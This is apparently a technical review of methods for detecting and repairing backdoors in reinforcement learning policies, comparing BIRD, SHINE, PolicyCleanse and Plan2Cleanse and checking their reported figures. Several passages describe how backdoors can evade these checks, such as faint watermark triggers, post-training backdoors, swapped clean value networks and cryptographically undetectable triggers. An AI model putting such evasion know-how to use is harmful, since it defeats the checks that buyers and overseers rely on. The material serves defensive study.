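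Some patch backdoors may also miss the threshold. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence based on shifts in a policy's action probabilities, reports the damage from each variant of TrojDRL. In Breakout, the two targeted variants cut the average score from 445 to about 30, but the variant without a target action cut it only to 213, a φ of −0.52. BIRD would therefore classify this policy as clean even if it reconstructed the trigger perfectly. A threshold of −0.5 would catch it but would also produce more false alarms.

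### What F1 means with ten policies

For each scenario, Chen and colleagues trained five backdoored and five clean policies and measured how well BIRD separated them. They report the F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of backdoored policies flagged, FP the number of clean policies flagged and FN the number of backdoored policies missed. A perfect result scores 1. With five backdoored and five clean policies, finding every backdoor with one false alarm gives 10/11 = 0.909, and missing one backdoor with no false alarms gives 8/9 = 0.889. Flagging all ten policies without testing them gives 10/15 = 0.667.

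In three scenarios, they also replaced the reward-reduction score with the size of the reconstructed pattern. The table shows both F1 scores and the results that could have produced them.

| Scenario | F1, lost reward | Results that fit | F1, pattern size | Results that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.909 | 5 found, 1 false alarm | 0.571 | 2 found, no false alarms; or 4 found, 5 false alarms |
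| COMA | 1.000 | 5 found, no false alarms | 0.347 | None |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.667 | 5 found, 5 false alarms; 4 found, 3 false alarms; or 3 found, 1 false alarm | 0.263 | None |

BIRD did very well in the first two scenarios. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, its result is no better by this measure than flagging every policy, and is consistent with BIRD having judged between five and seven of the ten policies correctly. This fits the earlier calculation that the attacker's own trigger does not reach the threshold in that game.

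The reported F1 scores for pattern size are hard to accept. No classification of five backdoored and five clean policies gives an F1 of 0.347 or 0.263. Chen and colleagues say they tuned the size threshold carefully and report the best result, but a threshold above the size of the largest pattern would flag all ten policies and score 0.667, which is higher than any of the three reported scores. Averaging over several runs could explain the impossible values, but not why a tuned threshold did worse than flagging everything. The argument against using size is still reasonable, because small patterns can affect clean policies too, but these numbers don't show how much better the reward-reduction score is.

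An experiment in Space Invaders also gives some idea of how stable BIRD's verdicts are. Chen and colleagues varied the shape and size of the trigger and the share of poisoned training data, and compared each new set of five backdoored policies with the same five clean ones. The F1 score was 1.0 for the standard trigger, 0.909 for a circle and 0.833 for a 5 × 5 square. These scores mean that BIRD wrongly flagged no clean policies with the standard trigger, one with the circle and two with the square. Since the clean policies were the same each time, the verdict on at least some of them must have changed between searches. A tester should therefore run the search several times before relying on its verdict.

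Five clean policies are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if none causes an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence limit, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. This matters to a buyer because backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice than in a test where half the policies have one. Suppose one policy in 100 has a backdoor, and BIRD finds every backdoor but also flags one clean policy in five, as it did in Qbert. Among 1,000 policies, it would correctly flag 10 and wrongly flag 198, so only about 5% of its alarms would be real.

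### Whether BIRD found the attacker's patch

BIRD can also repair a policy, and the repairs help show how close its patterns are to the real triggers. The simplest repair is to retrain the policy with the correct rewards while the reconstructed pattern is in view. If the pattern matches the trigger, the policy should learn to ignore both.

This simple repair mostly failed. In COMA, the backdoored team won 93.0% of its games without the trigger and 1.3% with it. After retraining with BIRD's pattern, the team still won only 6.7% of games with the real trigger. BIRD had correctly flagged all five of these backdoors, but it did not recover the trigger closely enough for the team to unlearn it.

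Chen and colleagues improved the repair by first finding the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed pattern and resetting their weights to zero. With this step, the team won 90.7% of games with the real trigger. In Qbert, the average score with the trigger rose from 150 to 12,694, close to the normal 13,488. They found that the reconstructed and real triggers activate many of the same neurons, which explains why resetting these neurons weakens both. A successful repair therefore suggests that BIRD found the right backdoor, but it doesn't show that the reconstructed pattern looks like the attacker's patch.

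### Extracting the trigger from failed runs

BIRD and Neural Cleanse have to work out what a trigger might look like without ever seeing it. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, consider an easier situation, in which an attacker has already used the trigger against a policy in operation. The defender has recordings of the policy's runs, and the trigger appears somewhere in the ones that the attacker sabotaged. SHINE extracts it in two stages:

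1. Train a model to predict the result of each run from its steps, and pick out the steps in failed runs that influence the prediction most. SHINE uses an existing method called EDGE for this.
2. Find the smallest part of the observation that makes the policy choose the same actions at those steps, and blank out the rest. The average values in the remaining part are the reconstructed trigger.

In Pong, for example, a policy normally moves its paddle according to the ball's position. If the defender blanks out the ball, the policy's action changes, so the second stage has to keep the ball. When the trigger is present, however, the policy takes the attacker's action wherever the ball is, so the defender can blank out everything except the trigger without changing the action.

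The second stage learns the probability θ that the mask keeps each pixel. A smooth approximation to this random choice allows the use of gradients, and a penalty keeps the mask small. If the resulting mask covers more than a set share of the observation, such as 5%, SHINE rejects it as too large to be a hidden trigger.

Yuan and colleagues measured fidelity, or how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one in position and value. An exact match scores 1, but the two ratios in their formula would then be 0, so they presumably subtracted them from 1. They compared SHINE with three methods designed for classifiers, including FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger through its effect on the network's internal features, and STRIP, which needs inputs that already contain the trigger.

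| Method | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Team battle game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.936 |
| FeatureRE | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.896 |
| STRIP | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.934 | 0.811 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.217 | 0.045 |

SHINE's lead over Neural Cleanse is much larger than its lead over FeatureRE. Yuan and colleagues argue that all three classifier methods are limited because they ignore the sequence of decisions. FeatureRE also ignores it but reached 0.936 in Pong, so this cannot be the main reason for Neural Cleanse's low score.

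SHINE can work with few failed runs. Its fidelity in Pong was 0.998 with 1,000 runs, 100 of which had failed, and 0.978 with 200 runs, 20 of which had failed. Choosing the right steps seems to matter more than the number of failures. A backdoored Pong policy scored about 0 on average in the poisoned environment, on a scale from −1 to 1. Repairing it with SHINE's trigger raised the score to 0.73, but only to 0.11 when SHINE used every step instead of the most influential ones.

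However, the repairs are an imperfect check on fidelity. In Pong, FeatureRE's trigger had a fidelity of 0.936, but the repair based on it raised the score only to 0.12. SHINE's reconstruction of a larger, 6 × 6 trigger was only slightly more accurate, at 0.959, but the repair based on it reached 0.71. In other games, a policy can recover much of its score without a reconstructed trigger. When Yuan and colleagues continued training the backdoored Space Invaders policy in the poisoned environment, its average score there rose from 108 to 639. The repair with SHINE's trigger reached 833, higher than the 685 the policy originally scored without the trigger. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the additional training.

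### Why SHINE cannot clear a new policy

SHINE depends on recordings that contain the trigger, so a buyer can't use it to check whether a policy is safe before its first use. If the buyer tests a backdoored policy in a clean environment, every failed run will have some other cause. SHINE might then pick out a ball that the policy misjudged, or find nothing small enough to count as a trigger. Neither result would show whether the policy has a dormant backdoor.

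SHINE is also not designed to determine whether a policy has a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues suggest applying the repair to any policy, since it reduced clean policies' performance little or not at all. In Breakout, for example, a clean policy's average score in the clean environment fell from 27.5 to 26.3. But this repair also takes place in the environment where the attacker shows the trigger, so it doesn't help a buyer who has never seen an attack. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the first attack could be harmful in critical applications, and they present SHINE as a way to prevent the attack from succeeding again.

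BIRD is the more relevant method for testing before release, but it requires a clean environment and the policy's own value network. A dishonest vendor could supply a backdoored policy together with a value network taken from a clean policy, which would remove the signal that guides the search.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Independent evidence for SHINE is weak. Plan2Cleanse (by a different Chen et al. from BIRD), which searches for triggers by planning, reports a failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's improvements on Atari games, despite running the official code, trying to tune it and exchanging emails with SHINE's first author. The attempt measured the repaired policies' performance, so it does not show which stage of SHINE caused the failure.

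Yu and colleagues' comparison seems to contradict this, because SHINE repairs policies very well in it and BIRD somewhat less well, while Neural Cleanse does poorly, which they attribute to inaccurate triggers. However, many of their scores match the original papers' scores after a simple change of scale. For example, in SHINE's own evaluation, the clean Breakout score is 22.33 before the repair and 25.35 after it. Yu and colleagues start from a policy that scores 445.3, and 445.3 × 25.35/22.33 is 505.5, exactly the score they list for SHINE. In BIRD's evaluation, the score is 298 before the repair and 320 after it, and 445.3 × 320/298 is 478.2, the score they list for BIRD.

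The same calculation reproduces their clean scores for SHINE in Space Invaders and Pong, and for BIRD in Space Invaders and Seaquest. They may have rescaled the published results instead of measuring the scores again, so their table should not count as an independent replication of either method. They also report that reconstructing a trigger took 12 minutes with BIRD and 4.8 hours with SHINE.

The evidence for BIRD is somewhat better. In the Plan2Cleanse experiments, Chen and colleagues used BIRD to repair policies with 3 × 3 triggers. In Pong, the average score with the trigger present rose from 0.03 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. In Breakout, it rose from 16.3 to 19.9, compared with 22.9 for the backdoored policy without the trigger. Neural Cleanse lowered the Breakout policy's score to 6.5 with the trigger and 8.2 without it. These experiments tested only repair, on policies already known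 to have a backdoor, so they provide no new evidence on how often BIRD would wrongly flag a clean policy.

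## Searching for triggers made of an opponent's actions

BIRD and SHINE look for triggers by altering or masking what the policy observes. In a two-player game where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent, as in BackdooRL, a tester can instead control the opponent and try different moves until the policy's performance collapses. This requires a simulator but only black-box access to the policy. A real opponent could make any of the moves the search tries.

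The search is difficult mainly because there are so many possible moves. In the race between human-like bodies, the opponent sets 17 numbers at every step, so a trigger lasting 25 steps consists of 425 numbers, and the tester doesn't know how long the trigger is. The policy also takes a while to fail after the trigger, so the tester can learn little from a move's immediate effect about whether it was the right one.

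### Training an opponent to set off the backdoor

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, published in 2023, began by looking at how a backdoored policy behaves once its backdoor is active. They found that it did worse than a clean policy even when the opponent stood still or moved at random. The difference was hard to see at first but clear after about 40 steps. They therefore train a probing opponent in three repeated steps:

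1. The opponent plays N steps against the tested policy, whose weights stay fixed. At each step, the opponent's reward is the tested policy's reward with the sign reversed. N is 10 for human-like bodies and 40 for ant-like ones.
2. The opponent stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the tested policy's rewards.
3. If the tested policy has collapsed, the opponent receives a bonus of 1,000. Otherwise, it receives a penalty of 1,000. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then updates the opponent.

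The opponent therefore learns to maximise

−Σ γᵗ R_t + γᴺ B, with the sum running from t = 0 to N − 1

where R_t is the tested policy's reward at step t and B is the bonus or penalty. Before the first collapse, every run ends with the same penalty, so only changes in R_t can tell the opponent which moves are promising.

The pause in step 2 is the part of the method most specific to backdoors. An opponent that does well by blocking or pushing stops blocking or pushing during the pause. This gives a clean policy a chance to recover, while a policy with an active backdoor should keep failing.

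For human-like bodies, a collapse means a fall. For the ant-like ones, Guo and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), as Neural Cleanse does for patch sizes. They run the tested policy 500 times against a motionless opponent and reverse the sign of each return, so that higher values are worse. A collapse is any value above

median + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

A backdoor may activate from only some starting positions, so the whole training process runs several times, each with a different random seed that fixes the start. One successful run is enough to classify the policy as backdoored.

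Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies in each of four games. Within 2,500 training iterations, they identified every backdoored policy with no false alarms. Because they tested only 50 clean policies per game, the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-alarm rate in each game is still almost 6%. The 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card, but the first trigger usually appeared within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours.

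A single random seed was much less reliable. After 2,000 iterations, its chance of success was at least 11.6% for ant-like bodies and 36.6% for human-like ones. These minimums probably come from variants in which the backdoored policy stands still or moves at random. Guo and colleagues found backdoors of this kind harder to detect than those that train the policy to fail quickly.

They also report that three random seeds were enough to detect every backdoor. If each attempt has an 11.6% chance of success, three independent attempts would find a trigger only 31% of the time (1 − 0.884³), and a tester would need 25 attempts for a 95% chance of finding one. The three-seed claim must therefore apply to easier backdoors.

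The backdoors in sumo wrestling were very easy to find. The backdoored policies often failed when the opponent did anything unusual, and even an untrained probing opponent could trigger the backdoors. Guo and colleagues suggest that these policies had overfitted to the moves of normal opponents. Finding backdoors in this game is therefore weak evidence that training the probing opponent works.

### Planning the moves with a tree search

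In *Plan2Cleanse*, published in May 2026, Chen and colleagues search directly for the sequence of opponent moves that minimises the tested policy's return, instead of training a probing opponent. They use Monte Carlo tree search, as adaptive stress testing does, but each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent. They simulate each run up to a fixed depth of 10 steps for the Humanoid race and 60 for the Ant race.

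The program then replays the highest-scoring sequences and accepts those that make the policy fail according to a task-specific rule.

The opponent's moves are continuous, so the search can't try them all. It chooses which ones to try using Voronoi optimistic optimisation, which *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) explains in terms of cells. A move's cell contains every point closer to that move than to any other move tried so far. With probability ω, the search picks a new move from anywhere in the range. Otherwise, it picks one from the cell of the best move so far.

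Suppose a move consisted of only two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the hip and one for the knee, so that all possible moves form a square. The search has tried the middle of each quarter, so each quarter is one cell. The move at (0.5, 0.5) has done the most damage, so the search picks most of its new moves from the top right quarter. If it tries (0.8, 0.8) and that move does more damage, the best cell becomes the corner beyond the line halfway between these two points, about 6% of the square. If the new move does less damage, the best cell is the rest of the quarter, about 19% of the square.

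The search can draw random moves until one is closer to the best earlier move than to any other, so it doesn't have to calculate the borders of the cells. This also works when a move consists of 17 numbers.

The value of a move depends on the best continuation found so far:

Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γ max Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

where a_t is the opponent's move, r_t is the tested policy's reward with the sign reversed, and the maximum is over the next moves already tried. Suppose three continuations of one move reduce the policy's return by 1, 2 and 40 points, while every continuation of another move reduces it by 15. The first move has the lower average, 14.3, but its maximum is 40, so the search favours it. The tree search in adaptive stress testing uses averages instead. The maximum makes sense here because the tester needs only one sequence that works.

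A sequence's score is the maximum of its results, so one lucky result can mislead the search. If the policy falls once by chance, the sequence keeps its high score even if the policy does better later. Replaying the sequence before accepting it reduces this risk.

### What counts as a trigger

| Task | Rule for accepting a sequence |
|---|---|
| Humanoid | The tested robot's centre of mass suddenly drops, meaning that it falls |
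| Ant | The return is an outlier compared with the returns from 500 random move sequences |
| Wireless network | The attacker's device breaks another device's connection although its signal had been stable |

The Ant rule uses the same formula as PolicyCleanse, but with random moves as the reference instead of a motionless opponent. If returns under random moves were normally distributed, about one random sequence in 32,000 would cross the threshold.

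In the wireless task, the tested policy controls a simulated mobile network, deciding which base station serves each device and how much power to use. The attacker controls one device, and the trigger is a sequence of signals from it. Chen and colleagues group these backdoors by responsiveness, or how often the trigger activates them, which ranges from only rarely to almost every test.

### Finding the region of a patch on Atari

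For Atari games, Chen and colleagues treat the search as a tree with only one level. They divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid of 12 × 12-pixel cells. They then paint over one cell at a time, filling it in from its surroundings, and check whether the policy's action changes. If exactly one cell changes the action, that cell gets a vote. After many frames, the cell with the most votes is the suspected location of the patch.

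This does not recover the patch itself, because the program returns the average appearance of a cell, and a 4 × 4 patch fills only 16 of the cell's 144 pixels. The method also needs frames that already contain the trigger, since a clean image has no patch to paint over. Like SHINE, it therefore can't clear a policy before the first attack.

Chen and colleagues tested four patch shapes, using 1,000 frames for each with the trigger appearing at a rate of 10%.

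| Policy and patch | Frames with exactly one vote | Votes for the patch's cell |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, equals sign | 62 | 44 |
| Backdoored, cross | 50 | 35 |
| Backdoored, checkerboard | 64 | 60 |
| Backdoored, square | 15 | 14 |
| Clean, with a patch in view | 18 | 9 for the leading cell |

The location was usually right, but the difference between backdoored and clean policies is less convincing. Their rule accepts a trigger if one cell has more votes than any other. The clean policy's leading cell got nine votes, so the policy would meet this condition unless another cell tied with it. They consider the policy clean because its leading cell did not get more than half of the votes, or even 1% of all frames. The square got 14 votes, or 1.4% of frames, so the second criterion leaves little margin.

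### Detection rates and random moves

For the tasks with move sequences, Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies per environment. Some triggers were movements they designed by hand, such as bending a particular limb, and others were random sequences. They ran each search with 500 random seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the share of seeds for which each method found at least one valid trigger. The last column is an estimate based on the results for random moves.

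| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves | Random sequences that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Humanoid | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Wireless, most responsive | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 | 1 in 76,000 |
| Wireless, moderately responsive | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Wireless, least responsive | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 | 1 in 66,000 |

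Plan2Cleanse did best on every task except the most responsive wireless backdoors, where PolicyCleanse was slightly ahead. Plan2Cleanse's lead was largest on the least responsive ones. PolicyCleanse might have done better with more episodes. In its original evaluation, it reached about 80% on Humanoid after 3,000 episodes, and Chen and colleagues say the 60.9% they measured after 1,000 episodes fits that trend.

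A tester can repeat the search, so the share of backdoored policies caught can be higher than these rates. If each attempt has a 73.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, three attempts have a 98% chance of finding at least one trigger. At a success rate of 12.1%, a tester would need 24 attempts for a 95% chance, and at 1.5%, 199 attempts, or 199,000 episodes. The most difficult policies could require more attempts, since the rates are averages over policies and varied considerably for the least responsive backdoors.

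Chen and colleagues also report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulation steps per trigger on Humanoid and 384 on Ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. If finding the first trigger took 46 steps, the search would have needed fewer than five ten-step runs to find a sequence that random moves hit once in 33,000 tries. The figure may instead be an average over many triggers, most of which the search found quickly once it had one to start from.

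### How wide the triggers are

The results for random moves show how many different sequences activate each backdoor. On Ant, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 episodes is 58.6%, which implies a probability of about 0.0009 per episode. On Humanoid, the probability per episode is about 0.00003.

Both probabilities are surprisingly high for triggers of this kind. A ten-step sequence on Humanoid contains 170 numbers. If each number only had to fall in the correct half of its range, a random sequence would succeed once in 2¹⁷⁰ tries, or about 10⁵¹. A tester would expect one success in 33,000 if only 15 of the 170 numbers had to fall in the correct half. The policies evidently fail in response to a large family of sequences, not just the attacker's exact moves.

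On Ant, the triggers were so wide that PolicyCleanse did almost no better than random moves with the same number of episodes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ant's limited range of motion, which makes it easier to hit a trigger by accident. The original PolicyCleanse evaluation did not test random moves as a separate method, so it could not show how much training the probing opponent helped. On Humanoid, this training raised the detection rate from 3% to 61%.

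The wireless results are harder to interpret. Random signals succeeded at rates of 1.3%, 2.0% and 1.5%, with no consistent decline as the triggers activated the backdoor less often. The rates should have declined if the triggers were equally wide. The less responsive backdoors may have wider triggers, or some of the successes may have been ordinary disconnections.

A backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger would be much harder to find. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tested PolicyCleanse on backdoors in which an ordinary program, rather than a trained network, recognised the trigger and switched to a failing policy. PolicyCleanse had an average AUC of 0.503 on these, no better than guessing, compared with 0.718 on trained backdoors. The test measured how well it flagged individual steps just after the backdoor activated, which is a different task from deciding whether a policy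 has a backdoor.

Guo and Huang say the failure occurs because a programmed backdoor bypasses the policy's learned parameters. That seems incomplete, because PolicyCleanse doesn't use those parameters. More likely, the program responds to a much narrower set of moves, so the probing opponent almost never activates it and has nothing to learn from.

### Low returns and clean policies

Plan2Cleanse searches for moves that lower the policy's return, and its objective does not refer to a backdoor. The adversaries that beat KataGo also looked for such moves, and KataGo had no backdoor. A sequence that Plan2Cleanse accepts could therefore expose a natural failure rather than a backdoor.

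The best evidence against this explanation is that Chen and colleagues found no valid triggers when they ran the full search on clean policies in every environment. They also found no false triggers in 100,000 episodes on Ant and Humanoid with random noise added to the rewards. This suggests a low false-alarm rate per episode, but a buyer needs to know how often the search would flag a clean policy, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many clean policies they tested. Their "normal" baseline has a detection rate of zero on every task, but it is a backdoored policy in ordinary play, so it cannot show how a clean policy responds to a hostile search.

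The short searches probably help avoid false alarms. On Humanoid, the opponent makes only ten moves at the start of a race, when it may be too far away to push the other runner, so a clean policy has little reason to fall. A longer search could also find natural failures, and any that ended in a fall would satisfy the rule for Humanoid. PolicyCleanse's pause offers some protection, but a clean policy that has lost its balance can also keep falling after the opponent stops.

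Chen and colleagues also measured how far the sequences they found were from the attackers' triggers. On Humanoid, the average distance was 2.5 for these sequences and 3.7 for normal moves from a clean policy. On Ant, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. This is weak evidence that the sequences activate the same backdoor, because the search draws its moves differently than a trained policy does, and this alone could change the distances. A better comparison would be with sequences that the search tried and rejected.

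Their repair method provides some further evidence. When the opponent's move resembles one from a trigger found earlier, a second tree search replaces the policy's action with a better one. On Humanoid, this raised the backdoored policy's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. But the clean policy won only 47.0%, so part of the improvement probably comes from the extra planning rather than from finding the right trigger.

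### What guides the search before it succeeds

Like the other guided searches, tree search needs some sign of progress to succeed. In the wireless task, triggers were harder to detect when the devices were close to the base station, where strong normal signals hid the trigger's effect. When the devices were far away, Plan2Cleanse found triggers for 72% of random seeds, compared with 40% for PolicyCleanse.

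One experiment raises doubts about how much this guidance matters on the robot tasks. Chen and colleagues removed all rewards except a final +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and the detection rate stayed close to 1 on both Ant and Humanoid. With such rewards, the search gets no signal until a game ends, so it is unclear how it found triggers that random moves rarely found. Varying ω over a wide range also made little difference, so the contribution of the Voronoi cells is uncertain.

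Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating it with several random seeds. They argue that it is still much more likely than random testing to find them, because it concentrates on moves that harm the policy. But roughly one random sequence in 76,000 set off even the narrowest triggers in their experiments, so the results do not show how the search would perform on a backdoor that only the attacker's exact moves activate.

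## Where trigger search fails

A trigger search can find only the kinds of trigger it is designed to look for. For example, BIRD looks for a small, solid patch that raises the value network's predictions, and Plan2Cleanse tries a limited number of short move sequences. If the attacker used another kind of trigger, the search may find nothing suspicious, as expected for a clean policy. A tester therefore needs to know which backdoors a negative result rules out.

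### Small patches that stay in place

Chen and colleagues varied the trigger's shape and size in Space Invaders to see how much BIRD depends on them. The circle and the 5 × 5 square led to false alarms. They also tried a triangle, for which they report a perfect F1 score, and a 7 × 7 square, for which the score was 0.889 because BIRD missed one of the five backdoored policies but raised no false alarms. The errors show no clear trend with size, but the range of sizes was narrow, from 0.13% of an 84 × 84-pixel Atari image for a 3 × 3 patch to 0.7% for a 7 × 7 patch.

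A faint pattern spread over the whole image would be a harder test for BIRD. If the pattern changed each of the 7,056 pixels by 0.02, its size penalty would be 141, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 patch that changes each pixel by 1, so the search would tend to avoid the faint pattern. Chen and colleagues leave such watermark triggers to future work. BIRD might still detect the backdoor, since Neural Cleanse detected a watermark backdoor in a face classifier by finding a much smaller pattern that also activated it.

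Triggers that move cause a different problem. Yuan and colleagues assume that a patch has a fixed shape and location, and SHINE learns a single mask for all the steps it examines. If the patch could appear anywhere, the mask would have to cover the whole image, but SHINE rejects masks above a set size. With a limit of 5%, the mask can cover only 39 non-overlapping positions of a 3 × 3 patch. BIRD's pattern depends on the current observation, so in principle it can follow a moving trigger.

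Chen and colleagues tried to plant a trigger whose shape and location changed from state to state, but it did little damage even after careful tuning. It lowered the average Space Invaders score from 580 to 510, or to 445 in the version with a target action, whereas their fixed patch had lowered it to 19. BIRD's ability to follow a moving trigger therefore remains untested. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such triggers are impractical, and Ashcraft and Karra's policy did learn to respond to a lava cross that appears in different parts of the agent's view as the agent walks.

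Triggers that unfold over several steps also differ from the fixed patch. Yu and colleagues measured how much performance different defences restored while the trigger was present. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the policy performs as well as it did without the trigger.

| Backdoor | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard triggers | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Triggers over several steps, single agent | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
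| Triggers over several steps, team of agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Limited false rewards | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |

BIRD and SHINE both did worse on the less standard backdoors, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The first row averages scores that Yu and colleagues may have rescaled from earlier papers, so the rows may not be comparable. The table also measures repair, not detection, and a policy can recover without a reconstructed trigger. Applying the same formula to Yu and colleagues' results for plain retraining gives an average of about 0.62 on the standard triggers.

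### Rare but legitimate arrangements

Some triggers contain nothing foreign to the environment. Vyas and colleagues argue that defences tested on conspicuous patches will miss these in-distribution triggers. They tried one such defence, from Bharti and colleagues (2022). It finds the main directions in which clean observations vary and removes everything else from each new observation before the policy receives it.

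This filter removed a white square from the corner of Breakout's screen, because nothing like it appears there in normal play. It failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall, and the policy kept playing badly. Using more clean samples or changing the number of directions did not help. This is probably because tiles disappear during normal play, so the filter has to let missing tiles through. The trigger is unusual in how it combines with the surrounding tiles, and a filter of this type accepts most combinations of familiar elements. The filter also took several days to run, longer than it took to train the policy.

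Vyas and colleagues did not test patch optimisers such as BIRD, which might do better on the missing tile because it is small and stays in place. The lava cross is harder because it depends on how two objects line up, and both change position between episodes. The agent's view, which extends seven squares ahead and three to each side, also moves with it. A fixed patch would complete the cross only when it happened to line up with the wall.

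An optimiser that adapts its pattern to each observation could in principle paint a whole lava cross. But the painted lava would not exist in the real grid, and it might hide squares that the agent needs to see. A clean policy could also fail on these observations, so a large drop in reward would be weak evidence of a backdoor. A search over layouts avoids this problem by building a real cross, but it gets little guidance until the cross is complete.

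Vyas and colleagues therefore looked at the activity inside the network. They trained a backdoored policy that reached its goal in about 95% of ordinary episodes, as did a clean one. Some of the 256 neurons they examined behaved significantly differently when the cross was in view than when the goal was. They built a simple detector that needs no examples of the trigger:

1. Run the policy in 10,000 clean episodes and record the activity of 64 neurons.
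2. For each neuron, find the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles.
3. In later episodes, count the neurons whose activity falls outside their range, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

Each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time in clean episodes, so an average step has two or three such neurons out of 64. The threshold has to be high enough that these don't set off the detector. At its best setting, the detector caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one.

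That setting was the best of 720 combinations of nine ranges and 80 thresholds. Finding it required episodes with the trigger, which a real defender would not have. Vyas and colleagues also did not report, as a control, how a clean policy's neurons respond to the same cross. Any policy might show unusual activity when it sees a rare layout, in which case the detector would also react to harmless layouts.

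The detector reacts only once the trigger appears, so it cannot clear a policy before release. A tester could use the neuron count to guide a search over layouts only if nearly complete crosses also caused unusual activity.

### Value networks without the false rewards

BIRD finds triggers using the distortion that the attacker's false rewards cause in the value network, so smaller false rewards should give it a weaker signal. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, BIRD restored only 0.64 of the lost performance when the attack limited these rewards, about the same as plain retraining achieved on the standard triggers. But SHINE, which does not use the value network to find triggers, also fell to 0.72, so the weaker signal may not fully explain BIRD's result.

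An attacker who changes a trained policy may leave the value network unchanged. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) report that a backdoor added after training evaded two leading defences for deep reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues discuss how to extend BIRD to policies that come with no value network or with a deliberately clean one.

Some policies never had a value network. In offline reinforcement learning, developers train a policy on a fixed dataset of recorded observations, actions and rewards, without running it in the environment. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to copy the recorded actions and does not predict returns. BackdooRL's final policy also learned by imitation.

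*BAFFLE* tests policies from nine offline training algorithms, including behaviour cloning, on three simulated robots and a driving task. The attacker altered 10% of each dataset and had no access to the training process. Without the trigger, the policies' returns were on average only 3.4% lower than after training on unaltered data. When the trigger was present for 20 steps, returns fell by 47% in the driving task and by 54% to 65% in the robot tasks.

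All nine algorithms were vulnerable, with average losses ranging from 44% to 65%. Behaviour cloning lost 60%. In a milder test, the trigger lowered the returns of clean policies by 3.3% and those of backdoored policies by 27.4%, so most of the damage came from the backdoors rather than the disturbance itself.

Neural Cleanse identified only two of the 36 backdoored policies, one for a walking robot and one for the driving task. The method is known to struggle with backdoors that have no target action, like these, and with continuous actions, like the robots'. Both weaknesses probably contributed to the result.

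The other two detectors in the study look for poisoned observations instead of reconstructing a trigger. One, activation clustering, records the network's activity for a mixture of clean and triggered observations and divides the results into two groups. If one group contains less than 35% of the observations, it labels that group as triggered. Its average F1 score was 0.14 for the one-legged robot, 0.06 for the cheetah-like robot, 0.21 for the two-legged robot and 0.42 for driving. If a tenth of the observations contained the trigger, labelling every observation as triggered would give an F1 score of 0.18.

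Detection scores differed widely between training algorithms, which the averages don't show. In the driving task, activation clustering had a perfect score for one algorithm and a score of zero for three others, though all four were trained on the same poisoned dataset. How easily a detector finds a backdoor therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the trigger, and a detector that works for one algorithm may fail for another.

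*BAFFLE* does not test BIRD, SHINE or PolicyCleanse, so it leaves open whether methods designed for reinforcement learning would do better. Most of the nine algorithms train a value network on the altered rewards. If the developer kept that network, BIRD might be able to use it to guide its search, but behaviour cloning trains no such network.

A buyer cannot rely on further training to remove these backdoors either. After additional training on clean data equal to a tenth of the original amount, the average change in performance with the trigger ranged from −0.9% to 8.1% across tasks. However, a search would not have to find the exact trigger values, because adding random noise to the triggers barely weakened them, with the average loss changing from 31.0% to 30.4%.

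### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Some backdoors respond only to inputs that nobody can find without a secret key. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant one in any classifier. An efficient black-box test, which can only query the original and backdoored classifiers, has a negligible chance of finding any input on which they differ. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does.

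Suppose that activating a backdoor required guessing a 128-bit key. A tester who had tried a trillion keys per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. Unlike this calculation, the theorem also covers searches that choose each test based on earlier results. With such a backdoor, a search has no partial success to build on.

A policy also maps an input to an output, so the argument should also apply to its response to a single observation. If so, no computationally feasible black-box search can certify that an arbitrary policy from an untrusted vendor has no backdoor, however well the search performs on known attacks.

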